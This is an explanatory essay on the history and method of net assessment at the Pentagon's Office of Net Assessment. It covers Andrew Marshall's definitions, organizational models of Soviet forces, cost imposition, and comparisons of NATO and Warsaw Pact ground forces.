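# Net assessment as practised by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

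## What a net assessment is and what it is for

Net assessment compares the strengths, weaknesses and habits of military rivals, usually over decades, to judge where each side stands. In the United States, the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office dating from 1973, has written these comparisons for the secretary of defense. Andrew Marshall, an economist, developed the method and directed the office until 2015. His staff described the state of a competition, with its problems and opportunities, and left the choice of forces and strategy to others.

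Much of what the office wrote is still secret. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, found no textbooks on the method, only a few articles by former practitioners and courses at a handful of American universities. People mostly learned it by apprenticeship. An outsider has to piece the method together from memoranda and the bureaucratic quarrels behind them.

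### From RAND to the Pentagon

Marshall joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, in 1949. RAND was then developing systems analysis, the quantitative comparison of options by cost and effectiveness that later dominated Pentagon planning. Watts (2017), who served two tours under Marshall, describes early doubts about the method in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*. Marshall and Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, saw logical flaws in how studies such as the huge Strategic Bombing Systems Study of 1950 ranked options. RAND's economists called this the criterion problem, meaning that no general rule supplies the right measure of success.

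Marshall also spent years studying how Soviet military organizations behaved. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he and his colleague Joseph Loftus concluded that the German invasion had predisposed the Soviets to spend heavily on homeland air defense and theater-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union had a separate air defense service with a preeminent place in the military. Its ground forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, cared more about the continent than about reaching America. An analyst who assumed that Moscow shared the US Air Force's priorities would have missed this. Marshall brought this work together in a 1972 RAND paper on long-term competition, which relied on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality (decision makers with limited information and attention settle for good enough choices).

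By then Marshall was moving to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), where he ran a Net Assessment Group for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. One of his tasks was to get Kissinger better intelligence. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Net Assessment Group, National Security Council*, Marshall warned that the agencies could not improve their products without clearer guidance on what Kissinger needed. His other task was to produce a series of "national" net assessments across several departments, which went badly at first. According to a chronology in the papers filed with Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), the group proposed a study of the comparative efficiency and effectiveness of the US and Soviet military establishments on 1 August 1972. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, opposed doing it in an interdepartmental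 group or starting before there was a well understood method. In October Kissinger agreed to begin with a short study of definitions once the presidential election was over. Marshall was still waiting in March 1973, and proposed that the NSC give up if nothing began within a couple of months. He added that the net assessment effort serving Laird inside the Pentagon "never really produced anything".

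Kissinger ordered the study of definitions on 29 March. On 1 September the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) commissioned the first national net assessment, on what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. In October 1973 Marshall took the work to the Pentagon, where James Schlesinger, a former RAND colleague, was now secretary. Skypek, relying on an interview with Watts, dates Marshall's appointment to 18 October and adds that a Pentagon directive had created the post in December 1971, but the Department of Defense (2026), in its official list of key officials, starts Marshall's tenure on 16 November 1973.

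### Marshall's definition

Marshall described net assessment in a memorandum of 16 August 1972, "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments", two weeks after the group's first proposal. (Skypek cites a memorandum of the same title dated 10 April 1973.) He defined it as a careful comparison of US weapon systems, forces and policies with those of other countries. He wanted the comparison to be comprehensive, covering operational doctrine and practice, training, logistics, and how well equipment works, or probably works, in different environments. It also covers how each side designs and buys its weapons, and how this affects cost, performance and lead times.

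The last items are the unusual ones. A count of tanks shows who has more today, but not how long each side needs to field a new tank. If one side needs six years and the other needs twelve, that difference affects who will have the better tanks in twenty years.

Marshall called the intended use diagnostic. The assessor looks for places where either side does things efficiently or wastefully, and for areas where the United States has a comparative advantage, but makes no recommendation on force levels or force structure. Such a diagnosis is useful even before anyone decides how to act on it. The interdepartmental group that Marshall chaired in 1973 also defined the primary role of net assessment as "diagnosis", meaning "the clarification and structuring of emerging national security related problems or opportunities". Kissinger announced in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* that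 Nixon had approved the group's recommendations. Marshall had told Kissinger in March that such a group was unlikely to produce much of value and was best seen as a ploy to get the major players involved.

One reason net assessments leave out recommendations is that a recommendation needs a goal, and the official sets the goal. CNA's *What Would You Say You Do Here?* (2026), a primer from the US Navy's research center, argues that in any kind of analysis, an analyst who picks the best option imposes personal values unless the client has ranked the objectives. A second reason is probably bureaucratic. Marshall had already warned Kissinger that agencies shut out of a study could dispute its conclusions. If an office of a dozen people had told the Navy how many carriers to buy, it would have been drawn into the budget fight and had trouble getting honest data from the Navy afterwards.

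A net assessment can imply a recommendation without stating one. The 1973 order for the first assessment called for it to identify significant areas of American advantage and disadvantage. If an assessment shows that each dollar spent on bombers pushes the Soviets into spending several on air defense, a secretary of defense hardly needs a written recommendation to buy bombers. Assessors also give a kind of advice through their choice of topics.

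### What "net" means, and who needed it

In *Net Assessment*, a practical guide for military officers, Bracken (2006) explains "net" by analogy with "net profit". Just as a business subtracts its costs from its revenue, an assessor sets what the opponent ("Red") does against what one's own side ("Blue") does and reports the result. The analogy is imperfect because profit is measured in dollars, while bombers, radar crews and purchasing habits have no common unit, so the assessor has to weigh them by judgment.

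Bracken illustrates what happens without net assessment with an example from RAND in the 1950s. RAND analysts were estimating how badly Soviet bombers could hurt the United States. The bombers, the Bison and the Bear, had unreliable engines, and many would have failed over the Arctic on the way. Very few people in the intelligence community knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The studies therefore overstated Soviet power, and Pentagon readers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Bracken cites no document for the episode, so it serves better as an illustration than as proof, but the mechanism is plausible. The intelligence agencies study foreign forces, the military knows its own plans, both guard their information, and most people assume that somebody higher up is combining the two.

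Net assessments are therefore written for the secretary of defense, one of the few people who can demand both halves of the picture and act on the whole. Bracken doubts that the White House could have done the job, because its staff spends its time coordinating the bureaucracy. The Institute for Defense Analyses also judged net assessments better suited to the higher levels of government, in a 1990 report later summarized by USAID, the US foreign aid agency.

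Net assessments also take a long view because officials mostly work to the news cycle or to the four or eight years of an administration, and the changes that matter most in a military competition can be invisible on either timescale. When Bracken wrote, China had more than 800 missiles facing Taiwan, up from almost none twenty years earlier, but the change from one year to the next was small. Skypek illustrates this with two imaginary neighbors, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford precision munitions for them. When its economy grows, it buys the munitions, and Orange suddenly faces a more capable air force. Someone who had followed Green's aircraft, budget and economy together could have foreseen the change.

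Reputations for military strength also lag behind actual strength. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther, after interviewing leaders across Asia, declared Britain the strongest military power on the continent. Within months Japan had shown that he was wrong. Skypek writes that the scenarios usually extend twenty to twenty-five years ahead, and according to the 1990 report, assessors study patterns of behavior going back at least twenty years. One drawback is that a secretary who commissions such a study will usually have left office before anybody can check it.

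### How it differs from other analysis

Suppose that several kinds of analyst in the mid-1970s are studying the Soviet Union's large air defense force. They might ask the following questions.

| Kind of analysis | A question about Soviet air defense | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate | How many interceptors and missile batteries do the Soviets have, and how well do they work? | A description of one side |
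| Systems analysis | Which mix of bombers and missiles would destroy a given set of targets behind those defenses at the lowest cost? | A ranking of options |
| Forecasting | How likely is a new Soviet interceptor to enter service by 1985? | A probability or a date |
| Strategic planning | What should the United States build and deploy over the next ten years to get past the defenses? | A course of action |
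| Net assessment | As US bombers and Soviet defenses develop in response to each other, which side is gaining, and at what cost to each? | A diagnosis of the competition |

Practitioners care most about the comparison with systems analysis, because Marshall came out of that field. A systems analysis starts with a client who has to choose among courses of action. The analyst defines the objective, lists the alternatives, scores them and recommends one. This works well when somebody can state the objective and the options, but less well when the rival's behavior is what needs explaining. Bracken complains that such studies rarely allowed for bureaucracy. The Soviets never matched their weapons efficiently to American weaknesses. Design bureaus with political clout or prestige got more than their share of the money, and analysts who read a careful plan into the result misjudged Soviet strategy.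 Still, the two methods differ less than the polemics suggest, because systems analysis can also be partly diagnostic. CNA concedes that one option seldom wins on every criterion, and that a study's main contribution is then to clarify the trade-offs.

Net assessors also borrow from the other fields. They need intelligence estimates for the Red side of the comparison. They extrapolate trends, as forecasters do, but use them to build several plausible futures and assess the balance in each. Bracken is a little less strict about strategy than Marshall's memorandum. He writes that assessors rarely recommend a particular strategy but do define the features any good one should have, such as parts that work together.

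### Later definitions

People who worked in or near the office have since defined net assessment in different ways, and the differences affect which papers count as net assessments. Skypek quotes two short definitions. Eliot Cohen, a military assistant to Marshall in the 1980s, called it "the appraisal of military balances". A balance is one area of competition, such as ground forces in Central Europe, that the assessor treats as a unit. Stephen Rosen, a civilian assistant in the office, called net assessment "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war".

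Cohen's phrase would cover a good comparison of NATO and Warsaw Pact divisions on a single day. Rosen's would also require the comparison to show how each side's choices changed the other's, including what each bought and deployed in peacetime. One should not read too much into Cohen's brevity, because Skypek took the main headings of his own, much fuller scheme from Cohen's paper.

Skypek defines net assessment as a multidisciplinary approach that is "comparative, diagnostic, and forward-looking", and applies it to long-term political and military competition between states. His is the only one of these later definitions that includes diagnosis. A paper that ended with a list of weapons to buy could meet Cohen's and Rosen's definitions, but not Skypek's or Marshall's.

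Bracken defines net assessment as a practice, like managing a business, with skills that people can improve. He considers it neither an art nor a science. He also applies it broadly. The opponents he considers include a terrorist cell and a contractor doing business with the Army, and one of his best examples is General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler while Toyota and Nissan took its customers. Skypek writes that net assessors see relations between states as inherently competitive, but Bracken warns that focusing on rivalry alone hides other forces, such as access to energy, that ought to shape strategy. Bracken's view seems sounder, because assessors who assume competition everywhere will easily find evidence of it.

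For judging a finished assessment, Rosen's definition is the most useful test of the content and Marshall's the most useful test of the output.

### When the method suits a problem

Net assessment requires an opponent who adapts. Ordinary risk analysis is enough for floods, because a flood does not adapt when a city builds a levee. Net assessment also requires time. An official who wants to know whether Beijing will attack Taiwan this spring needs an intelligence estimate, because a study of twenty-year trends will arrive too late and address a different question. Systems analysis is quicker and gives a firmer answer when the objective is clear and the options are known, as in a choice between two trucks for the same job.

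Net assessment works better on problems that nobody has yet structured. According to Bracken, its usual tools are scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgment, none of which requires a well-structured problem at the start. He thinks that finding an important and neglected question often matters more than the technique. His favorite story is about Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn replied that he had assigned two junior people to the subject for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it. The story illustrates how neglected the subject was, though it doesn't show whether the two reached the right answers.

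Net assessment is also limited by access to information about one's own side. The assessor has to examine that side as candidly as the opponent's, but organizations do not readily hand over evidence of their own weaknesses. Without a sponsor who can get that evidence, the result is likely to be a threat assessment, which examines only the opponent.

### The office since 2025

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed a memo closing the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reported that the memo reassigned all the staff and cancelled related contracts. A New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, in a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion, and called the office "often secretive and sometimes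 opaque". Its defenders pointed to its record, which is disputed. A commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, credited the office with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. On the day of the closure, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, promised to rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities", according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

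In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget and, according to the Washington Post, a lower standing. The Department of Defense's August 2026 list still places net assessment under former and disestablished positions, and gives its closure date without mentioning the restoration. In an edition from June, the Department of Defense (2026) names no director of net assessment among current officials, though the compilers warn that the list is not comprehensive.

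The department's published remit is therefore the old one. Under Directive 5111.11, the director develops and coordinates assessments of the standing, trends and future prospects of US military capabilities and potential compared with those of other countries, to identify threats or opportunities. The director was also a principal staff assistant who reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary. Neither list shows whether that is still so. The reporting line matters a good deal to the method, because an assessor who reports through the head of policy or of a military service has to get an unwelcome comparison past the person it may embarrass.

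## Framing the competition and describing the rival

Before comparing forces, an assessor has to decide what kind of contest the two sides are in and what kind of opponent the rival is. Marshall addressed both questions in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (RAND report R-862-PR, April 1972). He wrote it for the Air Force, and it stayed secret until 2010.

### The argument of the 1972 report

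Marshall's summary, which Stephan Albrecht translated into German in RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), starts from the premise that the United States was in a long competition with the Soviet Union in strategic forces, meaning mainly long-range nuclear weapons. Marshall expected the competition to continue whatever the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced. Agreements could change its character somewhat, and American conduct could do so more, but neither would end it. He therefore thought the United States had to study the competition, check whether these premises held, decide what it wanted, and work out a strategy.

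Many supporters of arms control thought instead that each side's buildup closely followed the other's, so that American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. Marshall considered the usual versions of this idea either demonstrably false or highly doubtful, and wrote that the more serious secret studies nearly all found slower and more complicated interactions. Readers without clearances could not check those studies, but the general point has support elsewhere. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American planners agonized over a long-range Soviet threat while the Soviets were concentrating on their own neighborhood. An essay in the archive series of the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) warns that reasoning about arms competition from plausible first principles, such as that each side watches the other's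 programs and that both would like to spend less, can easily mislead.

The rest of Marshall's argument is about money. He wrote that the Soviets had passed the United States in the size of their strategic forces and in spending on them, though he granted that the spending was very hard to compare. In his view, American planners were still using methods from the years when the United States had a comfortable lead. They spent so much on hedging against unlikely developments that too little was left for the likely ones and for anything that would make Soviet problems worse. Marshall concluded that the United States was not an effective competitor and had to use its resources at least as efficiently as the Soviets did. Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, a review of a later Pentagon program built on these ideas, gives a slightly different standard, which is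 that the United States should reach its goals at less cost than the Soviets reach theirs.

Marshall's example was the ability to destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos and command posts. Suppose the Soviets build missiles accurate enough to do this, and the United States holds back, hoping they will stop. The United States then has to pay to protect its silos, or abandon them and lose the investment, while the Soviets have no such expense. Marshall objected that one-sided restraint lets the rival get more for its money. A supporter of arms control could reply that if both sides can destroy silos, both have a reason to fire first in a crisis, a danger that budget comparisons don't measure.

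Marshall's list of probable American goals included deterring attacks on the United States and its allies, keeping the competition stable, making accidental war less likely, raising American efficiency and complicating the Soviets' efforts to stay competitive. He accepted that such goals would conflict and thought only vigorous argument across the government could produce agreement on them. He gave no rule for trading one goal against another, which leaves the client to rank them.

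### Where to lead and where to follow

The most practical part of the summary concerns research and development. The United States had been able to lead in every technology it thought important, but Marshall wrote that with the Soviets closing the gap, it would have to lead in fewer. He wanted to know how the cost of leading in a field compared with the cost of following, in which fields the United States would gain most by letting the Soviets go first, and whether it could save money by doing so. He also asked where the United States had to stay ahead and where new research could create an advantage.

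Letting a rival lead in some fields can make sense, because the leader spends time and money on dead ends, while the follower can often see which approach worked and start from there. Following is riskier when a new weapon could do decisive harm before the other side catches up. An assessor answering Marshall's questions therefore needs to estimate, for each field, how long catching up would take and what could happen in the meantime.

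Marshall also wanted planners to steer the competition toward areas where the United States was strong and the Soviets weak. In Andre's account of this reasoning, a planner considering a new weapon should first ask what strategy would be advantageous in that area of the competition.

This is advice on strategy, but four months later Marshall wrote the memorandum that limited net assessment to diagnosis. His change of job explains some of the difference. At RAND he was trying to persuade the Air Force to adopt a way of planning, whereas in government he worked for officials who would choose the strategy themselves. Many of the questions he asked at RAND also suit diagnosis, because an analyst can report which technologies the United States leads in, or what trouble the Soviets are having with their submarines, without recommending anything.

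The objection is still partly right, because the questions rest on assumptions. Marshall told the Air Force that his framework would help it answer critics who judged weapons almost entirely by their effect on stability. He also proposed studies of the competition's history, which he already expected to support a public case that the competition was unavoidable. An office that starts with that expectation will probably not look for areas where both sides would gain if they stopped competing. Anyone judging a net assessment should check whether it addresses that possibility.

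### The proposed tools

Marshall named four kinds of analysis that needed work, including the force-planning game, in which teams play the two governments and build up their forces over many simulated years. The players must deal with the limits on both sides and the effects of each other's choices.

RAND had already tried this. *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) describes a RAND game called SAFE, whose players designed unrealistically efficient forces despite budget constraints that included limits on how they could split money between missions. They scrapped ineffective inherited weapons faster than real armed forces do, and spent more on research and new equipment and less on people and upkeep. An assessor who used the game's Red force as a forecast would therefore expect a more modern and coherent opponent than the one likely to turn up. Andre nevertheless rated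 planning games among the four most promising of the nine classes of tools he surveyed. They seem best suited to finding moves that nobody had considered.

Bayesian methods were Marshall's remedy for excessive hedging. They start with a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Take an invented case. An analyst puts the chance that the Soviets are building a nationwide missile defense at 10 percent. Satellites then photograph a large new radar. The analyst thinks such a radar would appear in 80 percent of cases if the program existed and in 20 percent if it did not. The revised probability is

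(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31.

A planner who assumes the worst would treat the radar as proof and pay for a full response. At 31 percent, it may be wiser to fund research and a few options, and to look for more evidence. Marshall expected these methods to give prudent rather than overly conservative results. But the starting figure and the two likelihoods are judgments, so an analyst who expects the worst can skew all three in that direction.

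He also wanted a running measure of how the United States was doing relative to the Soviets, which net assessment was meant to provide, and intelligence estimates based on better models of how the Soviets made decisions. He had been working on those models for more than a decade.

### A rival made of organizations

Most forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1950s and 1960s treated the Soviet Union as a single actor with a plan. Analysts inferred the plan, often from military writings, and deduced from it which weapons the Soviets would build. Marshall and Joseph Loftus reconstructed how Soviet forces had developed from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s, and concluded that the usual explanations were substantially wrong.

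They found an alternative in research on business. In Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, people in an organization stop searching once they find a good enough option, which Simon called "satisficing". Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a company's decisions result from bargaining among people and departments that want different things and act partly on habits formed in earlier years.

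Marshall proposed treating a military bureaucracy in much the same way, as an "adaptively rational, multiple-objective process". He identified three habits that could slow its response to new technology or a new threat. Leaders choose from the few alternatives that lower levels send up, and may take the first satisfactory one. Organizations avoid uncertainty where they can, and war is full of it. They also learn too much from single episodes, especially very pleasant or very painful ones, and later rule out options because of a lesson that no longer applies. Graham Allison, who worked with Marshall at RAND, made the approach famous. His RAND paper *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) sets "organization process" beside "rational policy" and "bureaucratic politics" as ways of explaining what a government does.

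A forecast of a rival's forces starts from what the rival already has. Most of a major power's military budget goes to existing programs, pay and overheads, which leaves little to reallocate in any year. Current forces and orders are therefore a good guide for about four or five years. Marshall argued that forecasting further ahead requires knowing how the rival's organizations make choices. In 1967 he offered two working propositions about the Soviet case: that parts of the military tried, fairly successfully, to keep their share of the budget, and that secrecy made Soviet forces even more a product of bureaucracy than Western ones. An analyst who accepts these propositions will project each service's budget share from its history and will want specific evidence before predicting a sharp change.

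Net assessment gives less weight to published doctrine. Under Stalin, Soviet military journals were stagnant, yet almost all the revolutionary programs, including atomic weapons and missiles, began in those years. After his death, officers argued a lot about doctrine while their forces changed little. When a tank marshal wrote in favor of tanks, Marshall suspected that the officer was speaking for the tank forces, whatever he personally believed.

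In August 1954 three RAND social scientists tried to work out where the Soviets would want to base their bombers. They considered distances to targets, favorable entry points, enemy air power, supply lines, weather and terrain, and settled on an area of western Siberia along the Trans-Siberian Railroad. Marshall and Loftus challenged them by asking why March Air Force Base, in California, was where it was. The United States had chosen its air base sites in the 1920s, when aircraft had short ranges and the job was to defend the borders. History might also explain the locations of Soviet bases.

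The answer mattered for war planning because bases deep in Siberia would be much harder to reach than old ones near the frontier. Loftus suspected that Soviet strategic forces were more vulnerable than they needed to be, for bureaucratic or political reasons. The question about March showed that the method would have failed for a country whose base locations were public, though it did not prove where any Soviet bombers were. Marshall and Loftus could not share the secret intelligence they had seen, and most of their colleagues were unmoved.

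The Soviet Union developed its aircraft and missiles in design bureaus, whose political clout Bracken stresses. In the 1970s, it fielded two new intercontinental missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, in largely overlapping roles. An analyst who assumes a single planner will look for two missions that required two missiles. But the missiles came from the rival bureaus of Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, and the leadership may have bought both because that was easier than disappointing either bureau. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If there were two missions, the next generation of missiles should depend on what those missions need, whereas if the bureaus were the cause, each should produce a successor.

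Bracken thinks the same approach applies to other countries. In 2006 he wrote that infantry generals were losing influence to civilian defense scientists in China, India, Iran and Israel, and he criticized studies of nuclear proliferation for treating such governments as single calculating actors.

Organizational explanations also have weaknesses. With enough bureaus and services to choose from, an analyst can explain almost any weapon after the fact. Marshall's 1966 paper makes a strong case that the old models failed, but he admitted that real insight into how military bureaucracies behaved was not yet available. Even a good history of a weapon may leave the main question open. In 1970 and 1971, Marshall guided CIA analysts through a study of the bureaucratic and historical origins of the SS-9, a heavy Soviet missile. The national intelligence estimate that followed was still ambiguous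 about whether Moscow wanted the ability to strike first. The fairest test of an organizational account is to write down in advance what it predicts that the single-planner account does not.

### Cost imposition and the B-1

A competitor can try to exploit a rival's strong habits. Marshall wrote in the RAND report that the United States could probably, to some extent, force the Soviets to spend more in certain areas, leaving them less money for weapons that threatened Americans more. Analysts now call this cost imposition. The standard example is the B-1, a bomber the US Air Force developed in the 1970s to get through Soviet defenses at low altitude.

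The B-1's supporters had reasons to expect it to keep the Soviets spending money on territorial air defense. The Soviet border was very long, and the curve of the earth hides a low-flying aircraft from ground radar until it is fairly close. The defender therefore needs many more radars, as well as interceptors that can pick out a target against the ground below. The Soviets also had a powerful air defense service that would want this equipment. Such spending would benefit the United States because air defenses could not be used to attack it.

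To show that the plan worked, one has to compare what the Soviets spent with what they would have spent without the B-1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bomber costs the United States $20 billion and that the Soviets spend $50 billion on air defense over the same years. If they would have spent $45 billion anyway, the bomber added only $5 billion to Soviet spending, a quarter of its own price. It might still be worth buying for its military value, but not as a way to drain the Soviet budget.

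The timing of the B-1 program is little help in judging whether the bomber drove Soviet spending on air defense. President Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977 and President Reagan revived it in 1981. If Soviet air defense spending had depended closely on the B-1, it should have fallen in between. But Carter went ahead with air-launched cruise missiles, which also fly low and call for much the same defenses, so steady Soviet spending would not settle the question. Better evidence would be a Soviet budget document showing that the air defense service won money by citing the B-1. Without that, the case rests on heavy Soviet spending on air defense while the United States kept building bombers, which several other things could explain.

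One explanation for the Soviet emphasis on air defense is the legacy of the German invasion of 1941 and of a strong air defense service, which Loftus and Marshall had stressed, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). Marshall dated this emphasis to Stalin's time, some two decades before the B-1 first flew in 1974. The Soviets also had hundreds of B-52s to worry about, whatever happened to the B-1.

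The Allied bombing of Germany is a better documented case of bombers drawing an opponent's resources into air defense. Drawing on Burton Klein, an economist on the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Watts reports that German spending on air defense weapons nearly tripled between 1942 and the first half of 1944, when it reached about a third of all munitions output. By the end of 1943 almost 70 percent of German fighters were in Germany or on the Western Front, which left the German armies in Russia badly short of air cover. Investigators could work from captured German records, and German leaders had made the shift in response to the bombing. But the Allies were dropping bombs, not just threatening to, and the US Eighth Air Force and British Bomber Command lost more than 11,000 aircraft between them in the campaign. John Kenneth Galbraith, Klein's superior on the survey, concluded that the campaign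 took far more output from the Allied economies than from Germany's. Watts considers that verdict too narrow because it leaves out effects such as the shortage of fighters in Russia. The case shows that a bomber threat can redirect an opponent's spending, but judging whether the trade is favorable takes a separate calculation, for which there is much less evidence in peacetime.

Marshall denied that Soviet forces followed American ones closely, yet he hoped to influence what the Soviets bought. The two views are compatible if cost imposition works by strengthening an existing habit. The Soviet air defense service could use a new American bomber to argue for keeping its share of the budget, even if the bomber would not persuade Moscow to create such a service from nothing. Relying on an existing habit makes the strategy more believable, but it also makes the effect harder to measure, because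 the stronger the habit, the more the Soviets would have spent anyway.

### The dispute over game theory

Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, described two schools of thought. The business-policy school applied corporate planning to the military competition, much as Marshall had drawn on the Harvard Business School. The other used microeconomics, particularly game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Shishko held that this approach could provide insights not otherwise attainable. Bracken, however, writes that in practice game theory has never proved all that useful in net assessment.

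The air defense case suggests that Shishko had a point. Imagine a single Soviet planner deciding whether to pay for defenses against American bombers. Let *C* be the cost of the defenses, *p* the chance of nuclear war, *L* the loss the country would suffer in one, and *r* the share of that loss the defenses would prevent. The planner should pay only if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

After the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ruled out nationwide missile defenses, American missiles could destroy most Soviet cities even if no bombers got through. That makes *r* small, so a planner of this kind would have spent little on air defense, but the Soviets spent a great deal. An assessor who had never done the calculation might not notice that this spending needed explaining.

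Game theory also shows a risk in cost imposition. If Soviet leaders realize that the United States is buying bombers mainly to make them spend, their best response may be to ignore the bombers and build more missiles. The United States would then have paid for the bombers without making the Soviets spend money to counter them. An assessor who relies on the strategy needs some reason to think that the Soviets would not respond this way.

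The calculation cannot explain why. Perhaps the air defense service was too powerful to cut, or the leadership remembered 1941, or Soviet planners thought *r* was larger than Americans did. Deciding between these explanations requires the kind of evidence Marshall and Loftus collected on budgets, careers and past choices. Bracken's criticism is fair when analysts treat the mathematical solution as a forecast. Shishko himself thought future research might combine the two approaches, and here they fit together well. The economic model shows what a single rational planner would do, and the assessor can examine the rival's organizations wherever the rival does something else.

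## Building the comparison

Marshall never gave his staff a procedure for turning facts about two rivals into an assessment. According to Watts, he compared the job to writing a doctoral dissertation, because no recipe guarantees a good one and the author has to add something new to what people already know. He assigned each staff member a balance and left them to work out how to assess it, which many found frustrating.

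He had a decent reason, because the criterion problem means that no fixed set of measures suits every assessment. An analyst who kept applying the same ones after the competition had changed would be answering an outdated question. But the result depends heavily on the author, and readers have no standard to check it against. Humberto Lopez Arellano (2017), a Mexican naval officer, still found no step-by-step explanation of the method when he wrote a master's thesis on it at the Naval Postgraduate School. He proposed twelve aspects for assessors to consider.

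Marshall did give some guidance on structure. In November 1976 he sent his staff a memorandum with preferred formats for the main Cold War balances. There were four of these: strategic nuclear forces, the military balance in Central Europe, the maritime balance (which stood in for the ability to project power overseas), and military investment. From the memorandum and later ONA documents, Watts reconstructs a general format in four parts:

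1. the basic assessment
2. long-term trends and key asymmetries
3. key uncertainties
4. emerging strategic problems or opportunities

Army Lieutenant Colonel Peter Bankson wrote ONA's *The Military Balance in Europe* in March 1978. Its comparison of ground forces in Central Europe illustrates the choices in each part.

### The basic assessment

In the first part, the analyst tells the secretary of defense how to think about the competition, including whether the American position is improving, deteriorating or staying about the same, and whether it is good enough to deter an attack. The analyst can't answer these questions without deciding what each side wants. NATO wanted to deter an invasion and, if that failed, to stop it. Soviet doctrine called for overwhelming numbers opposite a few sectors of the enemy's line. The CIA inferred from this in *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe*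 (1977) that forces which looked excessive to Westerners probably seemed adequate at best to Moscow. An analyst who judged Soviet aims from the size of the force alone could easily miss that.

The next decision is which forces to count. ONA's comparison covered ground forces deployed in Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East and West Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. It therefore excluded reinforcements from the United States and the western Soviet Union.

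Figures published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1988 show how much this choice matters. CBO counted 121 Warsaw Pact divisions and 72 NATO divisions that could eventually fight in the central region, a Pact advantage of 1.7 to 1. But only 40 of the Pact divisions were already in East Germany or Czechoslovakia, while 42 of NATO's were in or near West Germany. An analyst could honestly report either a clear Pact lead, which suits a war after months of mobilization, or rough parity, which suits an attack with little warning. An analyst who counts every reinforcement when assessing the risk of a surprise attack has probably not decided which of these wars to assess.

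### Trends and the weighted unit value

For the second part, the analyst has to choose data that are comparable over many years. Counts of troops and divisions would have shown little in this case. Philip Karber, an analyst at the BDM Corporation, found that the balance of these forces changed little between 1965 and 1977, although both alliances greatly increased and improved their weapons. Major General Paul Gorman described Karber's work in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1979).

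To capture the change in weapons, analysts used the weighted unit value (WUV), which the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency began developing in 1972. The calculation starts with a weapon effectiveness index (WEI), which compares each weapon with a standard one of the same type. For tanks, the standard was the American M60A1, with a score of 1.00. One formula for tanks was

WEI = 0.60*F* + 0.15*M* + 0.25*S*,

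where *F* is firepower, *M* mobility and *S* survivability, each relative to the standard tank. The analyst multiplies the number of weapons by their WEI, adds up the results within each category, multiplies by a weight for that category, and adds the categories together. The weights came from panels of military experts, whom the agency polled until they reached a consensus.

Watts gives an example for an imaginary US division.

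| Category | Weapons | Weapons × WEI | Category weight | WUV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,468 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,762 |
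| Mortars | 95 | 94 | 55 | 5,151 |
| Air defense weapons | 24 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| **Division total** | | | | **122,696** |

Rounding accounts for small differences. The tanks are 150 M60A3s with a WEI of 1.11 and 150 M1s with a WEI of 1.31. Together they score 166.5 + 196.5 = 363, and multiplying by 94 gives 34,122. Watts took the example from CBO, whose total of 122,305 differs from his mainly because CBO lists 240 launchers for the Dragon antitank missile and he lists 249. Dividing either total by 130,458, the score of a standard US armored division, gives 0.94 "armored division equivalents".

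Oddly, this division's rifles and machine guns outscore its artillery, because the formula gives the two-thousandth rifle the same value as the first. The weapon scores also vary. Gorman gives one list in which the Soviet T-62 tank scores 17 percent higher than the M60A1, and reproduces a chart by Karber in which the two are equal.

ONA's assessment showed NATO's total growing by 42 percent between 1965 and 1977 and the Warsaw Pact's by 69 percent. The Pact's advantage rose from 1.5 to 1 to 1.85 to 1. These figures don't quite fit together, since

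1.5 × 1.69 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 1.79.

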